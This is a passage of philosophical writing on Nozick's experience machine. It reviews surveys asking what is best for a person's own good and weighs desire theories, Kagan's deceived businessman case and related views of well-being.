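Moral and aesthetic values are harder to rule out in this way, because we can admire Molly's life much more than Polly's. The two marriages are a better test here than the twins. If someone says that the woman whose husband secretly stopped loving her is *much* worse off than the one whose husband still loves her, they probably aren't playing safe, and they have little reason to admire one woman more than the other.

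## What do people say when asked only about the person's own good?

Philosophers usually guess what most people think about such lives from their own reactions or their students'. A few have run surveys instead, and some of them worded the question so that participants would consider only the person's own good.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven versions of the thought experiment. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 16% said they would plug in. Of those who read a version about a stranger called Boris, 54.5% chose the machine for him.

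### What is best for Boris

In Weijers's scenario, Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers used a stranger with a divided past so that participants wouldn't favour an option just because it was familiar.

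He told participants to ignore any effects on Boris's "family, friends, any other dependents, and society in general" and to assume that the machines never fail. Then he asked, "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself in this situation?" The participants ticked one of two boxes and briefly explained their choice.

The words "for himself" make this a question about Boris's well-being. Participants who think Boris owes it to his children to stay in reality can still choose the machine as their answer, just as the mother who turned down a job abroad could agree that taking it would have been best for her. Nozick asked in 1974 whether you would plug in, which gives people no way to separate what is best for them from what they owe to others.

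But the instruction covers only effects on other people, so participants could follow it exactly and still prefer the real life because they admire it more or find the machine degrading. The answer boxes are also less precise than the question. They read "Boris should choose the Experience Machine life" and "Boris should choose the real life", without the words "for himself", so a hurried participant could easily tick the box for what Boris should do all things considered.

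Some surveys don't ask about anyone's own good. The Internet Encyclopedia describes one that Inglis ran at a Chinese university. She imagined a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides pure pleasure, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. Someone could say no because they think such a future would be an undignified end for humanity, and still think that everyone in it would be very well off.

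In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) separated the effects of his changes to Nozick's story. Removing distractions while still asking people about themselves raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 more, and giving the stranger a divided past added another 12.

People may want less for strangers than for themselves or their families, so the 12 points for the stranger may not measure only how many people refuse the machine out of duty to their own families. You might be satisfied if a stranger were comfortable and content, but want real friends and real work for yourself or your sister because you think these would be good for you both. If so, some people chose the machine for Boris because they gave less thought to his good, not because they saw it more clearly.

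The sample was also small. Rowland, who later adapted the survey, says 82 students read the story about Boris, but a note by Weijers gives the number as 77. The smaller number is probably right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5%, and no whole number of students out of 82 gives that percentage. With so few people, the true figure for similar students could easily be from about 43% to 65%, so we can't be confident that a majority would choose the machine. Weijers concludes only that this version provides no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

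### Making the happiness equal

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Weijers's scenario offers Boris much more pleasure in the machine than in reality. People who aren't hedonists might choose the machine for him because they think so much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in each place, and his future would be equally long and happy whichever he chose. The question and the two boxes stayed the same. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

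Both results can be right. Suppose people think the machine in Weijers' story would give Boris 30 extra points of pleasure. Someone who thinks living in reality is worth 20 points to him will choose the machine in that story and reality in Rowland's. Someone who thinks it is worth 50 points will choose reality in both. A hedonist will choose the machine in Weijers' story and rate the two options in Rowland's equally.

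So we can't treat the 54.5% as a count of hedonists, since many of them may have valued reality, but less than the pleasure on offer. We also can't infer from Rowland's result that people value reality highly, because someone who thought it was worth only a single point to Boris would have given the same answer.

Rowland finds further support for this explanation in De Brigard's studies. Half of the participants chose to stay in the machine when their real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco, but 87% chose to stay when it was in a maximum security prison. These figures suggest that people care about pleasure, but a group of only hedonists could have produced the same pattern, since prison is much less pleasant than Monaco. Rowland's own survey is better evidence that people also care about something besides pleasure.

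### The missing third box

Rowland's form did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good for Boris. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission "severely undermines" the study.

Rowland answers the criticism in a note. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. People who thought so should have split about evenly between the two boxes, but hardly anyone ticked the machine without some other explanation. Most of those who chose reality wrote that reality matters in itself.

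The argument about an even split is weak. Because of the freebie problem, even someone nearly sure of hedonism has a reason to choose reality, so many of the 73 could have seen almost no difference. The written explanations are better evidence. A reviewer of Stevenson's article similarly argued that undecided participants in the earlier surveys could have said so in their written answers or even added a box. Few people are likely to do that when a form tells them to tick one box and explain why, but more than one in 73 probably would if the view were common.

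The explanations are weaker evidence about whether people had Boris's own good in mind, since reality could matter in itself without benefiting him. Rowland asked what was best for Boris, so it is natural to read the answers as being about his good. But the explanations would be much stronger evidence if someone sorted them by whether people mentioned a benefit to Boris, such as having real friends, or only praised reality.

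The small sample matters less here than it did for Weijers. With 73 out of 81, the true figure for similar people is probably between about 82% and 95%, a large majority either way.

### The reasons people gave

Weijers also asked participants to explain their answers to Nozick's version. One wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 34% of those who refused, or about 22 of 66 people, rejected something the story had stipulated. Some of them feared that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss, so not all of them gave moral reasons. If this group includes everyone who mentioned responsibilities, at most about a third of the refusers gave a moral reason as their main one.

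Guido Löhr's 2018 study found that, among participants who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople either ignored part of the story or added something to it. Again, moral reasons account for only part of these figures, and the size of that part is unknown. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, quotes some of the philosophers' answers: "I cannot ignore my husband and son", "I cannot ignore the dependents", and "Gf [girlfriend] would be sad".

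The word "ignore" suggests that the first two philosophers had noticed they were supposed to disregard their families, but couldn't or wouldn't. They have spent years distinguishing, for example, what is good for a person from what that person ought to do. If even they answer this way, we can't assume that everyone else follows the instruction.

These reasons also may not all be moral. A woman who says that she can't ignore her husband and son may be thinking of her duty to them, or she may have what Wolf calls reasons of love. Or she may mean that a life without them would be bad for her. Her answer fits all three readings, but only the last is a judgement about her own good.

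Weijers attributed 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, for example when people called the machine "scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia objects that it is unfair to count this answer as a mistake, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. People who call the machine unnatural might mean that life in it would be bad for them. But they might also think it is no way for a human being to live, which is closer to the judgements about excellence that Silverstein and Sumner describe.

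These figures cover only what people wrote. Weijers warns that a stated reason may not be the real one, because people can reach a verdict intuitively and then look for a justification. He also sorted the answers by their main justification, so a count of moral reasons would leave out anyone who had one but gave a different main justification.

### Duty to family or the loss of a family

In 2018 surveys, Weijers went back to asking people about themselves. Participants imagined that it was 2062 and that they had been offered a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person, where life would be far more enjoyable and free of illness. They again had to ignore effects on other people and say what would be best for them to do for themselves. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% said that they should accept.

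This is far more than the 16% who accepted Nozick's original offer, but the words "for yourself" may not explain the difference, because Weijers also changed the story and recruited American adults instead of first-year students. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to give similar people the same story and ask half of them what they would do and the other half what would be best for them.

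Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family, friends and dependents had already entered machines of their own. Participants could have no more contact with these people whatever they decided, but the machine would supply improved imitations. In this version, 68% said that they should accept.

Weijers concludes that "reality isn't all that good without family". On this reading, participants judged only their own good, as he asked, and thought they would be worse off staying outside alone. But perhaps many people who read the first story couldn't set aside their duty to the families they would be leaving, and the addition removed that duty. If duty explains the whole change, it accounts for 26 percentage points of the 58% who refused the first offer, or almost half. The remaining 32% would still refuse with nobody close to them left to look after.

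A different addition to the scenario could separate the two explanations. Participants could be told that their family stays in reality but that a perfect double will take their place, so their relatives will never miss them and will be as well off as if they had stayed. This removes most of the duty to look after the relatives, but participants would still lose them by plugging in. If about 42% accepted, as before, that would favour the loss of relationships as the explanation of Weijers' result, while a rise towards 68% would favour duty.

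Replacing the machine with a pill doesn't help to separate people's concern for their own good from their concern for others. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they offered people a pill instead of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia describes the pill as changing how people feel but not what they perceive. Someone who takes it still lives among her friends and family, so she neither abandons nor loses them.

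In 2018, Weijers checked that participants were paying attention and hadn't rushed. These checks help show that participants read the instruction, but not that they followed it. He also compared those who accepted the first offer with those who refused. People who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, and those who said their lives were going well were more likely to refuse. We should expect this if people were thinking about their own good, because someone with a good life has more to lose. However, Weijers tested many possible differences and hadn't yet corrected for the likelihood that some would appear by chance.

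Buscicchi doubts that people can keep moral considerations out of their answers. He describes experiments in which Jay Van Bavel and colleagues asked people to judge the same actions either morally or in terms of practicality or pleasure. The moral judgements were faster and more extreme, and people were more willing to apply them to everyone. Buscicchi thinks judgements about the machine resemble these moral ones. But in the third experiment, each participant judged the same action both ways, switching within seconds. This suggests that people can separate the two kinds of judgement when a researcher clearly asks for each, although the machine surveys asked for only one kind.

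### Ratings instead of choices

Other researchers have avoided some of these problems by asking people to rate a life instead of choosing one. In Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues' *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, published in 2024, 1,253 people each read about a man called Richard and answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. In different versions Richard was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The researchers varied how happy he was, how successful he was, or how far he got the life he wanted, while trying to keep the other two the same. The average ratings were:

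| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody had to say that one life was better than another. If people cared only about happiness, the successful and unsuccessful Richards should have received about the same rating, but the successful one scored 1.3 points higher. The researchers stressed in every version of the success story that Richard was very happy and didn't care about recognition, so that participants wouldn't assume success had made him happier.

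Happiness made the largest difference overall, nearly three points, but about two thirds of that came from the gap between a sad Richard and one who felt neither happy nor sad. Going from neutral to high added about 0.9 points for happiness, 0.8 for success and 1.0 for getting what he wanted. The experience machine usually involves a choice between a good real life and a blissful artificial one, so the relevant change is from neutral to high, where people gave happiness no special weight.

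In a second study, 1,128 people rated lives in which happiness conflicted with one of the other goods. Happy but unsuccessful characters scored 5.02 on average, and successful but unhappy ones 3.89. The researchers conclude that laypeople think several things are good for a person and that happiness is the most important. They admit they can't be sure the happy characters were as happy as the successful ones were successful. They also contrast their results with a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 13% accepted hedonism and 77% said they would not enter the experience machine.

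These studies count against the claim that ordinary people are hedonists about well-being. They are weaker evidence about mental state theories in general, because Richard the famous painter has different experiences from Richard the unknown one. The famous Richard sees his work in galleries and hears people praise it, and someone could think these experiences are good for him even if they don't make him any happier.

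Research on deception is closer to the experience machine question. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), Kneer and Haybron ask whether ordinary people think that happiness and well-being depend only on a person's mental states. As Bronsteen and colleagues describe the first two studies, participants rated the life of a cheerful, satisfied man, then rated it again after learning that he feels this way only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. His experiences were the same both times, so if people thought only mental states mattered, their ratings should not have changed.

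The man's feelings had by far the largest influence on every rating. But the deception affected whether people said he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than whether they called him happy. Participants went further in an earlier survey by Haybron, described in the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*. They said that a man who wrongly believed everything in his life was going well was happy but did not have well-being.

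Participants may have thought they were expected to change their answer because they were asked for a second rating right after the deception was revealed. But people often like to be consistent, so they may have stayed close to their first rating. It would be better to give the two versions to different people, as Bronsteen and colleagues did with Richard.

The deceived man's ratings more likely fell because people thought it was bad *for him* that nobody loved him than because they suspected he had done something to make his whole family despise him. Kneer and Haybron found, in the case of the contented slave owner, that most people ignore a man's bad character when they judge his well-being.

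## If someone wants a real life, is getting one good for them?

People who say that Boris should choose reality may be judging what is good for him, or they may only be showing what they care about. On a desire theory, this difference seems to disappear, because if Boris wants real friends, having them is good for him. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, explains that desire theories appear to escape Nozick's objection because an ordinary life satisfies many of our desires about the outside world that a life in the machine does not. If such a theory is true, a hedonist can't say that people want reality even though it does them no good.

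The theory also has some independent appeal. In one of Heathwood's examples, Henry reads that knowledge is good for people, so he studies a textbook on insects. He learns a lot, but he doesn't care about any of it and never will. If he is no better off, perhaps nothing benefits a person unless he wants or likes it. Railton calls the opposite view "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

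But Henry's case suggests only that we must want or like something to benefit from it. To conclude that a real life is good for anyone who wants one, we would have to assume that getting what we want is always good for us, which most desire theorists deny.

### Desires about other people

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If getting anything you want is good for you, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says the trouble is that our desires spread so widely over the world that many of them have nothing to do with our own well-being.

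Some reasons for refusing the machine resemble Parfit's wish. A woman who stays out so that her brother won't be lonely, for example, wants something for him. Desire theorists therefore need a rule for which desires count toward a person's well-being, and the reply to Nozick depends partly on whether the wish for a real life counts under that rule.

Under one common rule, only desires about yourself or your own life count. This excludes Parfit's wish and the woman's wish for her brother, but includes the wish to live a real life and the wish to have a beautiful or excellent one. So if this version of the theory is true, hedonists can't explain refusals by saying that people want excellent lives but don't benefit from having them. They would have to rely on reasons that concern other people.

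The rule probably counts too many desires. Korva, the student who gives up meat for moral reasons, may want to be someone who doesn't do wrong. That is a desire about herself, but it seems odd to count doing her duty as a benefit to her, even one that her losses outweigh. The rule also leaves out some desires that it should count. Heathwood points out that a sports fan's desire for his team to win isn't about himself, but he seems to benefit when they win.

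Another rule counts only a person's aims, the things she takes steps to bring about. Parfit does nothing to help the stranger, so his wish doesn't count. Most of us have never had to do anything to keep our lives real, so our wish for a real life doesn't count either. But we do aim to write books and bring up children, which we can't do in the tank. On this rule, a real life benefits us mainly by letting us achieve aims like these. However, if Parfit had raised money for the stranger's treatment, the recovery would have been one of his aims, and the rule would count it as good for him.

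Many philosophers count only the desires we would have if we knew all the relevant facts and appreciated them vividly. This excludes the desire to eat a dish when someone doesn't know she is allergic to it, but not Parfit's wish, which involves no mistake. People who refuse the machine know how it works, so their desire for reality doesn't rest on that kind of ignorance either. But nobody has experienced a lifetime of bliss, and a hedonist may suspect that anyone who could vividly imagine it would stop caring about reality. A critic can't reply that ideally informed people would want whatever is worth wanting. Heathwood calls that move "closet objectivism" because it relies on a standard of value that doesn't come from anyone's desires.

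Some desire theorists accept that Parfit's life goes slightly better when the stranger recovers. They don't need a rule, but they must then also count the woman's desire for her brother's company as part of her own good.

### Sacrificing your own good

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, raises a second problem for desire theories. He targets the view that your interest lies in whatever you would most want to do, all things considered, if you had complete information. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, sets out the argument as follows. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed, and it has to leave you worse off than you could have been. But if you act voluntarily, you do what you most want to do. If you are also fully informed, the theory implies that you have done what is best for you. So, on this theory, nobody can knowingly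 sacrifice their own good.

Overvold imagines a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only valuable possession is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and have happy lives. In Heathwood's fuller version, the father knows that if he lived he would feel guilty at times, but would get over it and have a long and satisfying life. He has obviously sacrificed his own good, but the theory implies that dying was best for him.

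The same theory would imply that any fully informed person who refuses the machine is better off for refusing, so the case of the woman who gave up 40 points of well-being to stay in reality would be impossible. This would defeat the hedonist's reply, but that isn't a good enough reason to accept a theory on which the father's death is good for him.

Overvold would keep the theory but count only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed at the time. The sons can graduate whether or not their father is alive, so his desire for their education doesn't count. Your desire to climb a mountain yourself counts, because you can't climb it without existing. The wish for a real life also passes this test, for the same reason.

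The wish of a man who promised his dying sister that he would bring up her daughter also passes the test, because he wants to do it himself and can't do that without existing. If he gives up a lifetime of bliss to keep his promise, we would normally call it a sacrifice, but his desire counts as self-interested under the test. So a desire can pass the test and still not be about the person's own good.

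In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) works with a narrower set of attitudes. He defends the view that it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships they strongly and stably identify with. Most people identify with their work and friendships, so on this view losing the real ones would harm them. But many also identify with their children's success or a political cause, and Raibley lists the possibility of self-sacrifice among the objections his approach has to answer.

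Heathwood thinks we can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires. On his view, we should compare lives by the desires a person would have within each one, rather than by which whole life he prefers. The better life is the one with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, weighted by strength. The father prefers the life in which he dies, but he would have got much more of what he wanted in the longer one. The longer life would therefore have been better for him, so giving it up was a sacrifice.

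On this theory, a person's refusal of the machine expresses a single preference and can't settle which life is better for her. Suppose a woman would have 100 equally strong desires in either life, 30 about her own experiences and 70 about the world. In reality, 60 would come true and 40 would not, a balance of +20. In the machine, she would get all 30 of the experiences but none of the other 70 things, a balance of −40, so the real life is better for her.

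Suppose another woman has the same prospects in reality, but 70 of her desires are about experiences and 30 are about the world. The machine would give her a balance of +40, so it would be better for her than reality. She might still refuse it, perhaps because of a single promise, but she would be sacrificing her own good. So even if hedonism is false, hedonists can be right that some people who refuse the machine make themselves worse off.

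### What you never find out

The first woman's score of −40 includes 70 disappointments she never learns about. Desire theories usually count these, because on such theories all that matters is whether the world is as she wants it. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, doubts that they should. She imagines devoting herself to bringing up her children, who flourish largely because of her but live so far away that she never hears how they are. Their success is good for them, but she finds it strange to say that it benefits her.

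Shelly Kagan has argued for a stricter limit, that a benefit must change the recipient's mind or body. If so, having a real friend instead of a perfect imitation can't in itself benefit anyone, since it changes neither their mind nor their body. Hawkins suspects that this principle sounds plausible mainly because we think of people who never find out that their desire has come true. When someone runs a marathon and knows it, having really run it does seem to add something to her life.

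Hawkins therefore considers the view that events can make your life better or worse only if you know about them, though she is undecided about it. Heathwood discusses a similar condition as a way to handle the case of Parfit's stranger. The condition also gives the right answer about the sports fan, because he usually finds out the score.

But this condition changes the result for the first woman. In the machine, she never learns that 70 of her desires are unsatisfied, so they no longer count against her. She still gets the 30 experiences she wants, for a balance of +30. Her real life stays at +20, assuming she would know how everything in it turned out. The machine is now better for her, even though her desires haven't changed. So a desire theorist who adopts the condition may have to recommend the machine to someone who wants mostly real things.

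But the condition doesn't help hedonists with the twins. Molly knew about her successes, while Polly's were imaginary, so on this version of the theory Molly was still better off.

Hawkins notes that the condition also gives us a reason not to learn bad news. One remedy is to say that knowing the important facts about your own life is itself good for you. She finds this plausible when she imagines developing dementia and forgetting her children, since her life would seem worse even if she felt no loss. But a desire theory counts such knowledge as good only for people who want it, so anyone who thinks it benefits everyone has to explain that benefit by something other than their desires.

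### Believing that you have what you want

A theorist could go further and say that *believing* your desires have come true is enough to benefit you. Rivera-López treats this as a kind of mental state theory, because it makes no difference whether the belief is true. On this view, a woman in the machine who thinks she has written a great novel gains as much as if she had written it.

Rivera-López returned to the question in *Are mental state welfarism and our concern for non-experiential goals incompatible?* (2007), using the stone totem to argue that someone who accepts such a theory can still care about what really happens. So the novelist can refuse the machine without contradicting herself.

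That makes her refusal consistent, but not good for her. Once inside, she would believe that she had written the novel and that she knew she had, so on this theory she would lose nothing. Rivera-López anticipates the objection that her frustration would last only until she plugged in. He answers that she makes the choice beforehand, when she still knows that the machine would deceive her. That explains why she refuses, but if the theory is true, she is still giving up a better life, as the father did.

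Rivera-López largely accepts this when he compares a world where everyone is in a machine with one where nobody is. If the machines can never fail, he says, a mental state theorist has to rank the first world higher. He thinks this hardly matters in practice, because none of us is an all-powerful outsider choosing between worlds. But a theory of well-being has to rank lives correctly whether or not anyone can choose between them, and many people will find this ranking hard to accept.

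### People who would be glad to plug in

Desire theories have an advantage over hedonism when people want a real life, but some people don't want one. The philosophers Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argue that the experience machine threatens desire theories as well as hedonism, and Bramble agrees. He says that when we meet someone who would gladly plug in, we usually think they are making a mistake and would miss out on something, even if they understand their own desires perfectly. If he is right, reality is good for them whether or not they want it, as Nozick believed.

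If hedonists can use values other than well-being to explain why people refuse the machine, desire theorists can use them to explain our reaction to people who accept it. Suppose a man with no close ties says that he cares only about how his life feels. We may think he is making a mistake because we find fifty years in a tank ugly or unworthy of a human being, not because we think it would be bad *for him*. Bramble needs to show that our reaction is about the man's own good, and Bramble's description of the reaction doesn't show this.

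*The Desire Machine* describes a device that poses a problem for desire theories without deceiving anyone. Minor brain surgery makes you want everything that happens. You then return to the real world, where you have real friends and true beliefs, and get everything you want. But you also stop trying to change anything, and sink into "a pitiable lethargy". If well-being requires only real friends, true beliefs and satisfied desires, you should have the surgery.

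If the desires you have *before* the surgery decide whether it is good for you, you should refuse it, because you now want to finish your novel and afterwards you would no longer try. But the same reasoning would count against giving up almost any desire. It would be bad for a child who wants to be an astronaut to grow up into an adult who doesn't. If the desires you have *afterwards* decide the question, it makes sense to prefer desires that are easy to satisfy. It would then be better to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars, and best to want whatever will happen anyway.

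A desire theorist could instead allow only changes in desire that fit coherently with what you already want. The surgery is too sudden and drastic to qualify. But our desires at thirty are hardly a coherent extension of those we had at five, and we don't think growing up was a mistake. The coherence requirement also counts only against *entering* the machine. On this theory, someone who had lived with its effects from birth would still have an excellent life.

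The paper's own solution is to give more weight to satisfying *fitting* desires, which are desires for things worth wanting. Suppose that after the surgery you would have 100 satisfied desires with an average weight of 0.1, and that without it you would have 60 with an average weight of 0.8. The totals are 10 and 48, so you are better off without the surgery. On this view, well-being doesn't depend only on what you want and whether you get it, because some desires count for more than others whatever you think of them.

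It is less clear that the weights measure your own good. One of the paper's examples of an unfitting desire is wanting the injustices that occur in the world. Injustice is bad to want mainly because of what it does to its victims. The paper also says that people who use the machine are pitiable because of the kind of people they have become, which sounds like a judgement about excellence. A hedonist can agree that a real life is worth wanting and that wanting injustice is unfitting, but deny that either fact affects the person's well-being. To get from what people care about to what benefits them, we would need to know which things are worth wanting *for our own sake*, and hedonists and their critics disagree about that.

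### Do refusers think they are making a sacrifice?

The father knows he is giving up a good life. If people who refuse the machine are like him, they should say that plugging in would be better for them but they still won't do it.

In the first of Weijers's 2018 surveys, a majority said that turning the machine down would be best for them. If we take them at their word, they don't think refusing would be a sacrifice. This is evidence against the simplest form of the reply, on which most people see that the machine would be better for them but care more about something else. It is weaker evidence against the view that people confuse their own good with other things they value, because someone with that confusion would also say that refusing was best for her.

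We can't tell from Weijers's surveys how many people would knowingly make the sacrifice, because he asked some people what they would do and others what would be best for them. To count those who resemble the father, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions. Those who answered "I would refuse" and "the machine would be better for me" would be choosing against what they believed was good for them. They would also be rejecting the theory that Overvold attacked, since they would not believe that the life they most wanted was best for them.

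## Can judgements about well-being be told apart from other judgements about a life?

Asking the same people what they would do and what would be best for them helps only if they can tell the two questions apart. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt doubts that they can. As Bramble describes her view, when we imagine someone plugging in, it is very hard and perhaps impossible to have an intuition strictly about that person's well-being, because we are half aware of other considerations. The person's friends would suffer a loss, leaving them might be wrong, and the person may have most reason to stay. Our reaction could be to any of these. Bramble says that most commentators agree with Nozick that we can have an intuition about well-being alone. He cites two of them without giving their reasons, and he calls the matter "hardly resolved".

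Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that telling readers to ignore something doesn't always stop it from influencing them. She recommends describing details that would make it irrelevant. For example, we could describe a machine that has run for three hundred years without a fault, instead of stipulating that it never fails. She suspects our feelings about the machine might then become less negative. A researcher could test this by giving half the participants the bare instruction and the other half the details.

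Hewitt also points out that a hedonist can have good reason to value things other than pleasure for their own sake. Someone who keeps friends only for the enjoyment they bring will probably enjoy them less. So we might value friendship for its own sake even if hedonism were true. This explains why we care about our friends, but not why we would think that having them is good *for us*.

People can clearly separate well-being from other values in some cases. Heathwood describes Korva, the student who considers giving up meat, in detail so that readers can judge with some confidence which life is morally better and which is better for her. Most participants in Kneer and Haybron's survey drew a similar distinction when they said that a contented slave owner was doing as well as a contented doctor.

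But Korva's case is easy because morality favours one of her lives, while pleasure, health and closeness to her friends all favour the other. In the machine case, duty, beauty, excellence and meaning all favour the real life, and critics of hedonism think that well-being does too. So a reader who didn't distinguish well-being from these other values would give the same answer as a critic who kept them separate.

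### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan separates judgements about well-being from another kind of judgement about a life, which need not be moral or aesthetic. Weijers (2017) retells his example in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* Two businessmen died convinced that their lives had been a complete success. Each thought that his wife and children loved him, his firm was thriving and his community respected him. One was right. The other's wife was having an affair, his children and community were only using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt.

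Most people think that the second man's life went worse. Critics of hedonism conclude that he was worse off, although he felt just as happy. Kagan (1994), in *Me and My Life*, replies that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with a person's life going well. Together with his earlier article, *The limits of well-being* (1992), this gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-being is how well off a person is, so anything that benefits or harms a person in itself must make a difference to that person.
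2. A person consists of a mind and a body, whereas a life also includes events outside them, such as what other people do.
3. The deception made no difference to the businessman's mind or body.
4. So it didn't make *him* worse off, although it made his life go worse.

King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, explains that Kagan counts only non-relational facts about a person towards well-being, meaning facts about what the person is like apart from their connections to anything else. The businessman's pleasure as he walks through his front door is such a fact, but the falsity of the belief behind it is not, because whether the belief is false depends on what his wife is doing.

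If Kagan is right, a hedonist can agree that something went badly wrong for the businessman without finding a moral or aesthetic flaw in his life, which Sumner's separate dimensions of value would require. The hedonist can also answer Lin's comparison of two lives that feel the same by saying that one life went better but neither person was better off.

Kagan's argument doesn't prove hedonism, however. It allows changes in a person's body to count towards well-being, so a woman who climbed real mountains might be better off than her twin in the tank simply because she was fitter. It also allows mental states other than pleasure to count. A hedonist would need a further argument to rule out both.

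### Must a benefit change the person?

The third step supports the conclusion only if making a difference to someone means changing their mind or body. King doesn't assume this. He says that the facts that make up a person's well-being may be highly relational. For example, if friendship is good for people in itself, the facts that make up a woman's well-being include whatever makes it true that she has friends. It is a fact about the businessman that his wife doesn't love him, even though it also involves her.

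Kagan's restriction still has some appeal. If a taller man moves into your village, you may stop being the tallest person there, but nothing has really happened to you. Many people feel the same about events that never affect someone's experiences. As Bramble puts it, such events don't seem to "touch" the person.

But most people don't care whether they are the tallest in the village, whereas the businessman cared a great deal whether his wife loved him. One version of desire theory counts only desires about your own life. Derek Parfit calls it the "Success Theory" in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On this theory, a man who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if people deceive him, whether or not he finds out. Kagan has to reject the theory, but if his first step requires a change in mind or body, a desire theorist will think it assumes what he needs to prove.

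Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, has a different objection, that Kagan's narrower notion may not be the important one. Scanlon is concerned with how good a life is for the person who lives it, and he believes that false friends make it worse for that person. He suspects that philosophers have usually discussed this wider notion because it matters more, and he notes that Kagan acknowledges some question about how important the narrower one is.

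This objection seriously weakens the hedonist's use of Kagan's distinction. Suppose a doctor told a mother that her daughter was very well off but that the daughter's life was going terribly. The mother would not feel reassured, and she would probably want to know more about her daughter's life. If hedonism is true only of well-being in Kagan's sense, hedonists have defended the theory by narrowing what it is about.

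The blog post *Methods for Analyzing Well-Being* (2005) sees some appeal in both notions. It leans towards Kagan's view that successes a person never hears about don't make them better off. But it also suggests that a loving observer might wish a person success in their life, and "not merely in their person". If well-being is what we should want for people we care about, as Darwall holds, then it seems to include how their lives go.

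Weijers objects that deception on this scale would affect how the businessman felt, because his wife's hugs would lack some tenderness. He adds that the family wrongs the businessman, and that readers may think him a fool for not noticing and can't forget what he never knew. Weijers concludes that preferring the other man's life gives us no reason to think that deception is in itself bad for people.

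Weijers offers a different case, in which an atheist called Jenny loves discussing the arguments against religion with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly joins an obscure religion and hides it from her until they die together in a balloon accident, because telling her would spoil their conversations. His new faith celebrates marriage, so he becomes a more devoted husband and Jenny is happier. Weijers compares her with a second Jenny, whose husband never hides anything so important but who has a less happy life and a worse relationship. He asks which life is better for the person living it, leaving morality aside.

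A reader who chooses the deceived Jenny need not be a hedonist. She may think the deception was slightly bad for Jenny but the extra happiness more than made up for it. Weijers has also changed what the deception is about. Fred still loves Jenny, whereas the businessman's family and community were only using him. Someone who thinks it is good for people to be loved can therefore say that the businessman was much worse off than he believed, but that Jenny was hardly worse off.

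### Two parts of well-being

Stevenson takes up the distinction between a person and a life, but he thinks well-being consists of both how well the person is doing and how well their life is going. On his view, people are trading one part against the other when they answer questions about the machine.

Suppose a life in the machine scores 90 for doing well and 20 for going well, while a real life scores 55 and 60. Someone who gives these two parts of well-being equal weight will prefer the real life, by 115 to 110. Someone who gives doing well twice as much weight will prefer the machine, by 200 to 170. They disagree even though both are thinking only about well-being and neither is biased or has misunderstood the story. Stevenson uses such differences in weighting to explain why people's intuitions about the machine differ so much.

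The proposal also limits which theories of well-being can be true. Stevenson says that a theory can't explain how a life goes well if it counts only experiences as good for people, and can't explain how a person does well if it counts no experiences as good for them. He favours theories that count some experiences and some other things as good for people. If he is right, hedonism can explain at most how a person does well.

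But hedonists can accept everything Stevenson says about trade-offs and reject only his label. One woman stayed out of the machine because of the 50 points of other value in her real life. Stevenson could say that some of those points measured how well her life was going and were part of her well-being too. She would make the same choice either way. So we can't learn from the trade-offs whether a life's going well is good for the person or good in some other way.

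King argues that both are part of a person's own good, and that they can conflict. In his example, Frances leaves art school during a recession. In one possible life, her parents support her for a year, and she is comfortable and happy while she paints people struggling with poverty. In the other, she works two badly paid jobs and is miserable, but she still paints excellent pictures on the same theme. The two lives are otherwise the same, including the recognition for her art. King thinks that the year of hardship may make Frances's whole life better *for her*, because success that grows out of hardship suits her values and her work.

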